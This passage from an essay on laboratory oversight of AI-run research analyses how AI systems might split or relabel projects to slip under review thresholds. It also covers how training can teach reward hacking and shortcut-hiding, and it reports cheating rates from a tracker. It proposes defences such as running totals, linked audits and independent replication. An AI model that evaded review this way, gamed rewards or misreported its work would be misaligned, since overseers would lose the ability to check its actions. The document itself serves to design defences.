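The exemption doesn't cover systems that profile people. Providers don't need prior approval to use it, and the law firm Freshfields describes the procedure as self-declaration.

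Much depends on how the provider describes the system's purpose. For example, software might filter benefit applications before an official makes the final decision. The provider could call this preparatory, even if the official rarely looks at the applications the software filters out. That description would be true, but it would omit the software's influence on who gets help.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would make such claims harder to sustain. Adding a human reviewer would not by itself make a system low-risk, and preparatory work would lose the exemption if its output materially influenced an individual case. The draft also addresses splitting: authorities would treat AI systems that together influence a decision as one system, including a group of AI agents whose linked actions serve a high-risk purpose.

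The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July, confirms that a provider must also document its assessment before selling or using an exempt system and must register the system in an EU database. The Commission had proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the final law keeps it in a simpler form. A provider that misclassifies a system to get around the rules can be fined.

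Nobody yet knows how often providers will interpret the exemption too broadly. The rules for these listed uses will not apply until 2 December 2027, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

A research project's label can also be true but incomplete. An AI system might use the label "routine maintenance" for a change to the software that monitors other experiments. The label may well be accurate, but the change affects how people would detect a dangerous project, so it belongs in the high tier. A rater should therefore give little weight to the label and ask what the work could do or change.

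### When splitting pays

Whether a proposer gains by splitting depends on four quantities:

- *E*, the cost of explaining, including the wait and the risk that a reviewer refuses;
- *D*, the extra cost of doing the work in parts;
- *q*, the chance that someone detects the split; and
- *F*, the penalty if they do.

Splitting pays when

*D* + *q* × *F* < *E*

Suppose that the threshold is 500 processor hours and a system cuts a 1,000-hour project into ten parts of 100 hours. Auditors examine a random 5% of low-tier projects. The chance that they examine at least one of the ten is

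1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

An auditor who examines one part will see an ordinary 100-hour experiment, so the audit deters splitting only if the auditor can tell that this part belongs with the other nine.

To see how much this matters, suppose that explaining the project would cost the system the equivalent of 60 processor hours and that splitting it costs an extra 20. The expected penalty then has to exceed 40 hours to make splitting unprofitable:

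| How often an auditor recognises the link | Chance of detecting the split | Penalty needed, in processor hours |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 40% | 100 |
| Half the time | 22% | 180 |
| One time in ten | 5% | 820 |
| Never | 0% | No penalty is large enough |

A smaller audit also weakens the deterrent. In the earlier example with 240,000 proposals a week, a thousand reviewers had time to examine only 1.4% of low-tier projects. At that rate, the chance that they examine at least one of the ten parts falls to 13%.

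Splitting the project into more parts doesn't necessarily help the system avoid review. With 50 parts, a random 5% audit has a 92% chance of including at least one, although each part then reveals less about the whole.

### Learning to split without meaning to

A Colombian official must run another procedure for every extra contract. An AI system can write ten project descriptions in seconds, so *D* may be close to zero, which would almost eliminate the deterrent to splitting in Ivars and Olave Cruz's model. Developers can penalise splitting by lowering the system's reward, but only if they detect it.

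Training could teach a system to split projects even if the system has no information about the threshold. Suppose training gives a system 10 points for a successful result and subtracts 1 point if it has to write an explanation. The system tries the same problem four times and succeeds each time. Twice it proposes one large project, has to explain it, and scores 9. Twice it happens to use small experiments instead, which need no explanation, and scores 10. The average is 9.5. A training method like the one Tong and colleagues used, which reinforces attempts that score above the group's average, would make the small experiments more likely next time. After many rounds, the system could be splitting most of its large projects.

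The system could do all this without planning to deceive anyone. If a reviewer asked why it preferred small experiments, it might honestly reply that they tend to work well. A rule modelled on the US deposit law would miss this behaviour, because that law depends on purpose. The laboratory would do better to assess the projects' combined effect, whatever the system intended.

Penalties would also need care. If training penalises only the splits that auditors recognise, the system may learn to split projects in ways they miss, much as the model in Google's accidental training run stopped mentioning many of its shortcuts.

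Some models are probably much more likely than others to learn such habits. In December 2026, Gray Swan (2026), a company that tests the safety of AI systems, launched a public tracker that includes rates of reward hacking. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least across 25 scenarios, at 0.8%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most, at 62.8%. Claude Opus 5.5, which had the best research taste in TasteVal, cheated at a rate of 4.1%.

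Even low rates matter for a system that runs many experiments. If a model ran 24 experiments a week, each with a similar and independent opportunity to cheat, a 4.1% rate would mean cheating at least once in 63% of weeks, and a 0.8% rate would mean 18% of weeks. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's warning that small rates add up and its view that models often learn reward hacking in training.

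Gray Swan funds these public tests itself, though it also does private evaluations for AI developers. The published rates measure cheating on tasks, not how often a model would split a project to avoid review. Most real experiments probably offer fewer chances to cheat than scenarios built to test for it. Still, a laboratory using a model with a 50% cheating rate has good reason to audit more of its low-tier projects than one using a model with a 1% rate.

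### Running totals for each goal

A laboratory could add up the computing used by all projects with the same goal and require an explanation when the total passes the threshold. In the example, the sixth part would take the total past 500 hours, so only half of the project would run without an explanation. ACCESS's rule that researchers must combine closely related requests serves a similar purpose.

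The extra work for reviewers looks manageable. A system that runs 24 experiments a week with one goal, each taking three processor hours, would pass 500 hours in the seventh week. If 10,000 systems did this with separate goals, they would have to write about 1,430 explanations a week. Reviewing these at four hours each would take 143 full-time reviewers. In the earlier example with a thousand reviewers, this would take nearly half of the time left for the random sample.

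Deciding what counts as one goal is harder. If the system names its own goals, it can start a new total by renaming a project. If the laboratory defines a goal as broadly as "improve the language model", nearly everything will count towards the same total.

The automatic records could help identify split or relabelled projects. Software could link experiments that reuse each other's results, start from the same trained model or use the same unusual dataset, regardless of what the AI system calls them. Some links would be misleading, since hundreds of unrelated experiments might use one popular dataset. A person would have to judge the doubtful links.

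Totalling processor time also fails to catch findings that are dangerous only in combination, because the experiments behind them may use almost none. In subjects such as biology, a reviewer or a screening model would have to read the linked projects together and assess what someone could do with all of the results, much as the appeals court made the Forest Service consider the road and the logging together.

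### Raters who don't propose the projects

Czech and Colombian officials could manipulate a contract's value because they estimated it themselves. Using a rater other than the proposer removes that opportunity and, judging by Kanke's forecasting test, loses little accuracy.

A separate rater can't do much about relabelling if it sees only the proposer's description. A laboratory could have another model write a second description from the code, data and list of materials, without seeing the first. If the two descriptions differed on what the project could affect, the project would go to the high tier until someone resolved the difference. This takes more work than reading a summary, so the laboratory might do it for all projects in sensitive subjects and for a random sample of the others.

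The rater also needs access to earlier projects. If a high-stakes project is split into ten parts, a rater that assesses each proposal separately will correctly rate every part as low-stakes.

### Audits that follow the links

When auditors pick a low-tier project at random, they could also examine every project linked to it. A project split into ten parts has ten chances of being picked, so these audits would find heavily split projects more often than others. Reading the linked projects takes longer, but auditors would be reviewing the whole project instead of one part.

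The laboratory could also make the chance of review proportional to a project's size. Financial auditors do something similar when they give every dollar in a company's accounts an equal chance of selection, so that large items come up more often. Suppose the chance of review is the number of processor hours divided by 1,000. Reviewers would be certain to examine a 1,000-hour project. If a system split it into ten equal parts, each part would have a 10% chance of review, and the expected number of reviews would still be one. But the system would have a 35% chance of escaping review altogether, so this rule works better as a supplement to a running total than as a replacement.

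A laboratory could easily run economists' test for bunching. It could chart the hours that its systems request and look for a surplus just below the threshold. It could also move the threshold without telling the systems and see whether the surplus moves too, as it did in Colombia every January. Suppose the threshold is 500 hours, and 60 projects asked for between 475 and 500 when a curve fitted to the rest of the requests predicted 15. About 45 of them would probably be there because of the threshold, though the laboratory couldn't tell from the chart which ones.

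The chart would not reveal the project split into ten parts, because 100-hour projects are far below the limit. To detect this kind of splitting, the laboratory could check whether the number of linked small projects rises after it introduces or tightens a threshold.

### Making explanations cheaper

The other defences make splitting a project riskier, but reducing the processor time needed for an explanation removes the reason to split. In the worked example, splitting took 20 processor hours. If explaining took less than that, splitting would use more processor time than it saved, even without audits.

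A laboratory could reduce the work of explaining by asking only for things a reviewer can check, such as a numerical prediction, a comparison with the alternatives and a stopping rule. It could also leave the time spent on explanations out of the system's reward. In the training example, the large project and the small experiments would then all score 10, and training would not favour either.

Delays and refusals would still give a system reason to avoid review. A system that gets no reward while its proposal sits in a queue has a reason to prefer projects that can start at once. The laboratory could give it other work in the meantime and count a refused proposal as neutral. But if the laboratory rewarded refused proposals as much as successful projects, the system would learn to write proposals that reviewers were bound to refuse. Projects below the threshold would therefore probably keep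 some advantage.

Splitting depends on the difference in burden between the tiers, so a laboratory could also discourage it by requiring more of low-tier projects. Ivars and Olave Cruz conclude that officials split less when the simplest procedure is more burdensome. If every low-tier project needed a short form, a system that split a project into ten parts would have to fill in ten forms. But an AI system can write a form with almost no effort, so the forms would discourage splitting only if the laboratory deducted something for each one, such as a little processor time. That deduction would apply equally to the honest small experiments that the low tier exists to encourage. It therefore seems better to make the explanations above the threshold easier to produce first, and to add a deduction below it only if the records show that systems are still splitting their projects.

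## Major decisions that rest on unexplained early work

Suppose an AI system has spent eight months working out which web pages to use for training a multilingual language model. It has run 800 small experiments, all in the low tier, using about three processor hours each. The system then proposes a training run of 300,000 processor hours in 60 languages, using a filter that removes short pages. This run is in the high tier, so the system explains it. It predicts how much the filter will improve the model, compares the filter with the alternatives, and supplies a stopping rule and evidence that the run can do little harm. Nearly all the evidence comes from 40 of the small experiments.

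Those 40 experiments are the groundwork, the earlier low-tier results that the high-tier decision depends on. One of them is the cut to short Korean pages. The logs show what each experiment did and found, but nobody recorded why the system ran these experiments instead of others, and it may no longer be possible to find out. The tiered proposal assumes that reviewers can still check the groundwork when the high-tier decision comes up.

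### How true results can make a misleading case

The groundwork can mislead reviewers even if the system reports every number honestly. Suppose that none of the 800 changes it tried makes any real difference, but that random variation between training runs makes one change in 20 look like a clear improvement. The system then has about

800 × 0.05 = 40 improvements

to cite. A reviewer who saw only those 40 would find the case impressive, while a reviewer who saw all 800 would realise that luck could explain it.

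Repeating the 40 experiments would also expose the problem, since only about two would look like improvements a second time. Human science has had similar trouble. Mo notes that when researchers repeated a set of psychology studies in 2015, only 36% gave a statistically significant result again, though selective reporting is just one possible cause.

Repetition doesn't help if the system tested the filter only where it works. Suppose that the filter really does reduce the model's error by 2% in 20 of the languages, and really does increase it by 1.5% in the other 40. The system runs two experiments in each of the 20 favourable languages. All 40 experiments succeed, and they would succeed again. But the large run covers every language, so the average improvement would be

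(20 × 2 − 40 × 1.5) ÷ 60 ≈ −0.33%

and the model would get slightly worse.

The system may not have intended to mislead anyone. Outcome training rewards it for picking experiments that turn out well, so it will tend to try the filter in languages where it expects the filter to work. The better its research taste, the less its successes reveal about the languages it left out. The full log wouldn't help, because the system never ran the experiments that would have failed. If it had recorded its reason for choosing these languages at the time, such as "these languages have many pages that are only menus", a reviewer would have known that the results might not carry over to others.

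### Medical devices cleared by likeness

Under US medical device rules, a long series of decisions can rest on a weak starting point. Most devices reach the market through the 510(k) process, in which the maker shows the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an earlier one, the predicate. The maker rarely needs a clinical trial, and the predicate may have reached the market the same way.

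When Congress began regulating medical devices in 1976, it meant the riskiest ones to go through a stricter process, premarket approval. As a compromise, some high-risk types could temporarily use 510(k) instead. According to RAPS's *Regulatory 'Loophole' Allowing Unsafe Devices to be Marketed, Say Researchers* (2013), a news report from a professional body for regulatory specialists, the FDA still hadn't finished moving them to premarket approval in December 2012.

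One of the devices that benefited was the ASR XL, a hip implant in which a metal ball moves inside a metal cup. In *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip Implant* (2013), Ardaugh, Graves and Redberg found 95 different devices in its ancestry, going back to three metal hips from before 1976. Manufacturers had discontinued all three long before the FDA cleared the ASR XL in 2008, because patients who received them needed repeat surgery much more often than patients with other hips.

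The ASR XL also combined features that no earlier device had put together. Its surface, its metal-on-metal joint and the size of its ball each resembled a feature of a predicate. Ardaugh and colleagues called this a "split predicate". The large training run could have the same flaw. If the system had tested the filter, a new learning schedule and a new way of dividing words in separate small experiments, the combination could still fail even with every result correct.

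Australia's registry of joint replacements revealed the high rate of repeat surgery after nine months, so a clinical trial might have caught the problem. UCSF's *A Call to Prevent Unsafe, High-Risk Medical Devices From Reaching Patients* (2013), a statement from Redberg's university, adds that metal-on-metal hips often needed repair at four or more times the rate of traditional ones. A maker could cite a predicate that had been voluntarily recalled by its manufacturer, as long as neither the FDA nor a court had acted against that device.

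Surgical meshes, which surgeons use to support weak tissue, show how many new devices can descend from a few flawed predicates. In *The regulatory ancestral network of surgical meshes*, Zargar and Carr (2018) traced the ancestry of the meshes that the FDA cleared between 2013 and 2015. A typical mesh cited one predicate directly but had 33 in its full ancestry, spread over about seven generations. Only three of the 400 earlier devices had been recalled for serious flaws in design or materials, but 12 of the 74 new meshes with known predicates (16%) descended from at least one of them. A reader of the FDA's files could easily have missed this, because each file lists only the immediate predicates.

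*Use of Recalled Devices in New Device Authorizations* (2023) found that devices whose predicates had been through the most serious type of recall were 6.4 times as likely as matched devices to have such a recall themselves (95% interval 3.59 to 11.40). Some of this could reflect differences that the matching missed, and having a recalled predicate doesn't prove that a new device has the same flaw. *Identification of predicate creep under the 510(k) process* describes a slower danger, in which small differences between each new device and its predicate build up over repeated clearances.

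The FDA has required premarket approval for metal-on-metal total hips since May 2016, and its *Metal-on-Metal Hip Implants* lists no approved device of this type on the US market. The general premarket notification process has changed less. The FDA's *Best Practices for Selecting a Predicate Device to Support a Premarket Notification*, a nonbinding draft, advises choosing predicates that have had no design-related recall. The FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* still listed the final version as "under construction."

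Medical AI now relies on the same process. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) reports that 159 of the 168 machine-learning devices the FDA authorised in 2024 went through 510(k). Of the 141 different predicates that the makers mainly relied on, 50 didn't use machine learning.

### Free exploration, strict safety studies

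The FDA's *Good Laboratory Practice for Nonclinical Laboratory Studies* (2023) sets rules for the laboratory and animal safety studies that a company uses to support an application for a product. Each study needs a written protocol, a director with overall responsibility, a quality assurance unit and records that inspectors can examine. The rules don't apply to "basic exploratory studies", which look at whether a substance might be useful or what its physical and chemical properties are.

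A chemist can follow a hunch to a promising molecule without justifying it. The hunch doesn't count as evidence that the molecule is safe, because the company has to show that with new studies under the strict rules. For the training run, this would mean treating the 800 small experiments as the way the system found its idea, then testing the idea again under a protocol a reviewer had approved.

The rules also treat favourable and unfavourable evidence differently. If a laboratory refuses an inspection, the FDA won't consider its study in support of an application, but the company may still have a legal duty to submit the results. An AI laboratory could likewise refuse to count an unexplained experiment in favour of a large project, but still require the system to disclose any unexplained experiment that counts against the project.

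The FDA's rules on good laboratory practice have a gap that an AI laboratory shouldn't copy. The agency's *1981 Questions and Answers Good Laboratory Practice Regulations* (1981) explains that the rules don't cover a study that only collects baseline data on a species or strain of animal, even if the company may later submit the data. In the training example, the baseline is the unfiltered model that the system compared with each filtered one. If the system had trained that model badly, all 40 improvements would look larger than they were.

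A drug company usually knows beforehand which studies will support its application, and it has to tell contractors when their work is part of such a study. But the AI system ran 800 experiments before anyone knew which 40 would matter, so the laboratory couldn't have applied strict rules to those 40 alone.

### Data and tests that outlast the experiment

Small experiments also leave behind datasets, trained models and tests that later projects reuse. These can affect a large project even if its proposal never cites the experiments that produced them.

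Cloud and colleagues reported an example in 2025, which they called subliminal learning. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), they told one language model, the teacher, to display a trait such as an obsession with cats. They then had it write something unrelated, such as continuations of number sequences, and trained a second model, the student, on the output. The student sometimes picked up the trait even though there were no references to cats in the number sequences. It might name the cat as its favourite animal, or begin a reply with "Purrfect!"

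Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and also found it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Schrodi and colleagues later showed it in one of Google's Gemma models. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a retraining method that saves compute by adjusting only a small set of numbers added to the model. If that is right, a large run that trains the whole model might not produce the effect. OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so it is hard to know whether LoRA explains the results for its models.

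Suppose that in one of the 800 experiments, the system had an older model rewrite some Basque pages, and those pages are now in the data for the large run. A reviewer could read every page, find nothing wrong, and still miss a trait that the pages would pass on to the model trained on them. The reviewer would need to know which model wrote the pages and how that model behaves. An automatic record can supply the model's name even if the system never explains why it chose that model.

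Tests can also carry an early mistake forward. Carlucci and colleagues describe how this could happen in a company's software, a pattern they call "codebase saturation". An agent writes code and an explanation of it, a developer submits both, and reviewers accept them into the shared code. The agent then reads that code as background for its next task. Over months, the tests, the documentation and people's sense of what is normal come to reflect the agent's judgment, so any consistent bias in the agent ends up in the tests that should catch it. Carlucci and colleagues haven't confirmed that this is happening at any company.

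Coding agents may also modify their own tests more directly, as *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) warns. It follows an operator with no formal training in software engineering who had an agent build a healthcare platform that is now in use. In her workflow, confirmed findings became tests for later work. This is a sensible way to keep known faults from returning, but it can't add tests for faults nobody has noticed.

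Suppose the system in the training example wrote its own Korean test in the first week and included few short texts. A filter that removes short pages would score well on Korean in every later experiment, whether or not it improved the model's Korean. Repeating the experiments with the same test would not reveal the error. A laboratory could therefore move a test into a higher tier once many projects depend on it, even if it took only minutes to write.

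### Keeping trusted work away from less trusted data

Computer security has a formal way to stop unreliable material from influencing important work. In 1977, Kenneth Biba proposed giving every program and every piece of data an integrity level, which reflects how much damage tampering could do and how far people can trust the program. In the strict version of his model, a program can't read data below its own level or write data above it. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* explains that lower-level information could "pollute" whoever reads it. For example, a program that planned military supply routes couldn't use a road database that any user could edit.

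Biba also described two looser policies, which lecture slides from Purdue University compare with the strict one. In the low-water mark policy, a program may read less trusted data, but its own level then falls:

new level of the program = min(level of the program, level of the data)

In the ring policy, a program can read anything, because people trust it to handle bad inputs correctly.

The strict policy would forbid the system to cite its 40 unexplained experiments in support of the training proposal. The low-water mark policy would allow the citations but treat the whole case as low-tier evidence, even if 39 of the 40 experiments had passed a review. Under the ring policy, reviewers would read everything and judge how much to believe, which is roughly what happens if a laboratory has no rule about groundwork.

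The strict policy would waste much good exploration. In these policies, the level of a piece of data stays the same or falls, which makes sense when the worry is tampering. But a research result that passes a demanding test deserves more trust than it had before, so a rule for groundwork should allow a result's level to rise.

### The inheritance rule and what it costs

Under an inheritance rule, a result takes the highest tier of any decision that relies on it:

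tier of a result = highest tier among the decisions that depend on it, directly or through other results

The Korean experiment would stay in the low tier as long as it affected only other small experiments. It would move to the high tier when the system cited it in support of the large run, and someone would then have to explain and review it to high-tier standards.

The work grows quickly, because results rest on other results. Suppose that a decision relies on three results, that each of these relies on three earlier ones, and that this continues for four layers. The number of earlier projects is

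3 + 9 + 27 + 81 = 120

which would take 480 hours to review at four hours each. A fifth layer would add 243 projects and bring the total to 1,452 hours. The training proposal cites 40 results directly, so tracing its groundwork could easily reach most of the 800 experiments and take up to 3,200 hours.

Shared ancestors reduce the number of projects to review. Zargar and Carr counted 771 predicates behind the new meshes, but only 400 were distinct devices. If research overlapped as much, the 120 projects would shrink to about 62, and the review to about 250 hours. But much of the overlap was between the ancestries of different meshes, so a laboratory's review would shrink this much only if it covered several related projects.

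In the earlier example, the stakes of the year-long training programme were worth 1,000 hours of an expert's time, and reviewers caught half of the harmful programmes. On those assumptions, reviewing all 120 earlier projects would have to raise the chance of catching a harmful programme from 50% to 98% to justify the 480 hours it would take. If the stakes were ten times as high, an increase of about five percentage points would be enough.

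If the rule applied to every large project, it could defeat the purpose of having tiers. The earlier batch of 1,000 projects had 28 in the high tier. If each of those had 120 ancestors, there would be 3,360 ancestors before allowing for overlap, more than three times the number of low-tier projects in the batch. Most of the exploration that proved useful would then need an explanation.

The rule would also give a system a reason to cite fewer experiments. The laboratory would therefore have to use the automatic records, with the links Mo recommends between results, to work out what a proposal depends on, rather than rely on the system's own list.

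A laboratory can reduce the work of review by stopping at results that somebody has independently confirmed. If another team confirms the three results that directly support a decision, reviewers don't need to examine the 117 behind them. However, a reused test or dataset can carry a flaw from an early experiment into the large project, so the laboratory still has to trace where each came from. That requires a complete record, but not an explanation of all 120 results.

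### Checking groundwork when the reasons are gone

The inheritance rule establishes which results need more scrutiny, but it can't recover a reason that nobody recorded. There are four ways to check the groundwork afterwards. No study appears to have compared them for AI-chosen research, so the table applies each one to the problems in the training example:

| Remedy | What it can reveal | What it can miss | Works without the original reasons? |
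|---|---|---|---|
| Explain the experiments afterwards | Gaps in the argument | Reasons that the system made up to fit the results | Only as a new argument to test |
| Repeat the results that matter most | Lucky results | A favourable choice of languages, or a faulty test | Yes |
| Report every experiment tried | Failures that the proposal left out | Experiments that the system never ran | Yes |
| Have another team test the conclusion | Luck, favourable choices and faulty tests | Problems that appear only at full scale | Yes |

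**Explaining afterwards** is the least reliable option. The system already has the results, so it can easily find a reason that makes each experiment look like a wise choice. People may not understand the work well enough to correct the explanation. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* cites an experiment by Balepur and colleagues in which coding agents helped people finish a first task but left them understanding the code less well. Most of the benefit disappeared when they had to extend the work without the agent.

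A late explanation can still be useful if it makes a claim that someone can test. Suppose the system now says that the filter works because short pages are mostly menus. If that is right, the filter should do little good in a language whose short pages are mostly news items or poems. A reviewer could try the filter on such a language, which might reveal that the system had tested only favourable languages.

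**Repeating key results** takes little computing. Running all 40 experiments five more times would use 600 processor hours, 0.2% of the large run. If the experiments needed more computing, the laboratory could leave each result out of the argument in turn and repeat only those whose removal makes the case for the large run fail. Whoever repeats them should use newly written code and a different test where possible. Mo warns that bugs in code written by language models can produce wrong results without any visible failure, and rerunning the same code would repeat the error.

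**Reporting every experiment** is easy if the records are complete, because software can compile the list. The list should include runs that the system stopped early, since these are often the failures. For the training proposal, it would show 800 attempts and 40 successes, the number expected from chance alone. This remedy doesn't address the 40 languages in which the system never tried the filter.

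**Having another team test the conclusion** covers the most. The team would choose its own languages and write its own tests. If it picked six of the 60 languages at random, the chance that the filter helped in all six would be less than 0.1%, so the team would almost certainly find at least one language in which the filter does harm. It would also test the filter, the learning schedule and the new way of dividing words together. If the team is made up of AI systems, they should come from a different developer, as raters should.

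But the trial has to resemble the real project. The FDA reports that parts from failed metal hip implants had worn more than the makers' pre-clearance laboratory tests predicted, and it has since helped to develop tests with more extreme loads. A small language model might also respond to the filter differently from a large one, as small and large models did when trained on insecure code. The team could run the trial at two or three model sizes to see whether the benefit shrinks as the model grows.

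A laboratory can combine the remedies, starting with the easiest, without knowing why the system chose its experiments. It would first review the full list of experiments, which might be enough to reject the proposal. If not, it would repeat the key results, and then pay another team for a trial using perhaps 6,000 processor hours, or 2% of the large run.

The lost reasons matter more for the directions that the system never explored. A system with a hidden aim could steer its small experiments towards the large run it wanted and ignore a better approach, and the filter might still pass every check. To guard against this, the laboratory could ask a second system which approaches it would have tried, before showing it the proposal. Reviewers could compare its list with the log and run small trials of any promising approaches missing from the log. The trials might find a better approach, but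 they wouldn't reveal why the first system had avoided it.

Retesting also helps little if the large decision is irreversible and no safe trial closely resembles it, as with the release of a modified organism. The laboratory would then do better to follow the drug rules and repeat the decisive experiments under review, stating the reasons for each one before it starts. For 40 experiments at four hours each, that would take 160 hours of reviewers' time, far less than explaining all 800. If the laboratory knows from the start that a line of research is leading to such a decision, it could ask for those reasons when the experiments are first run.
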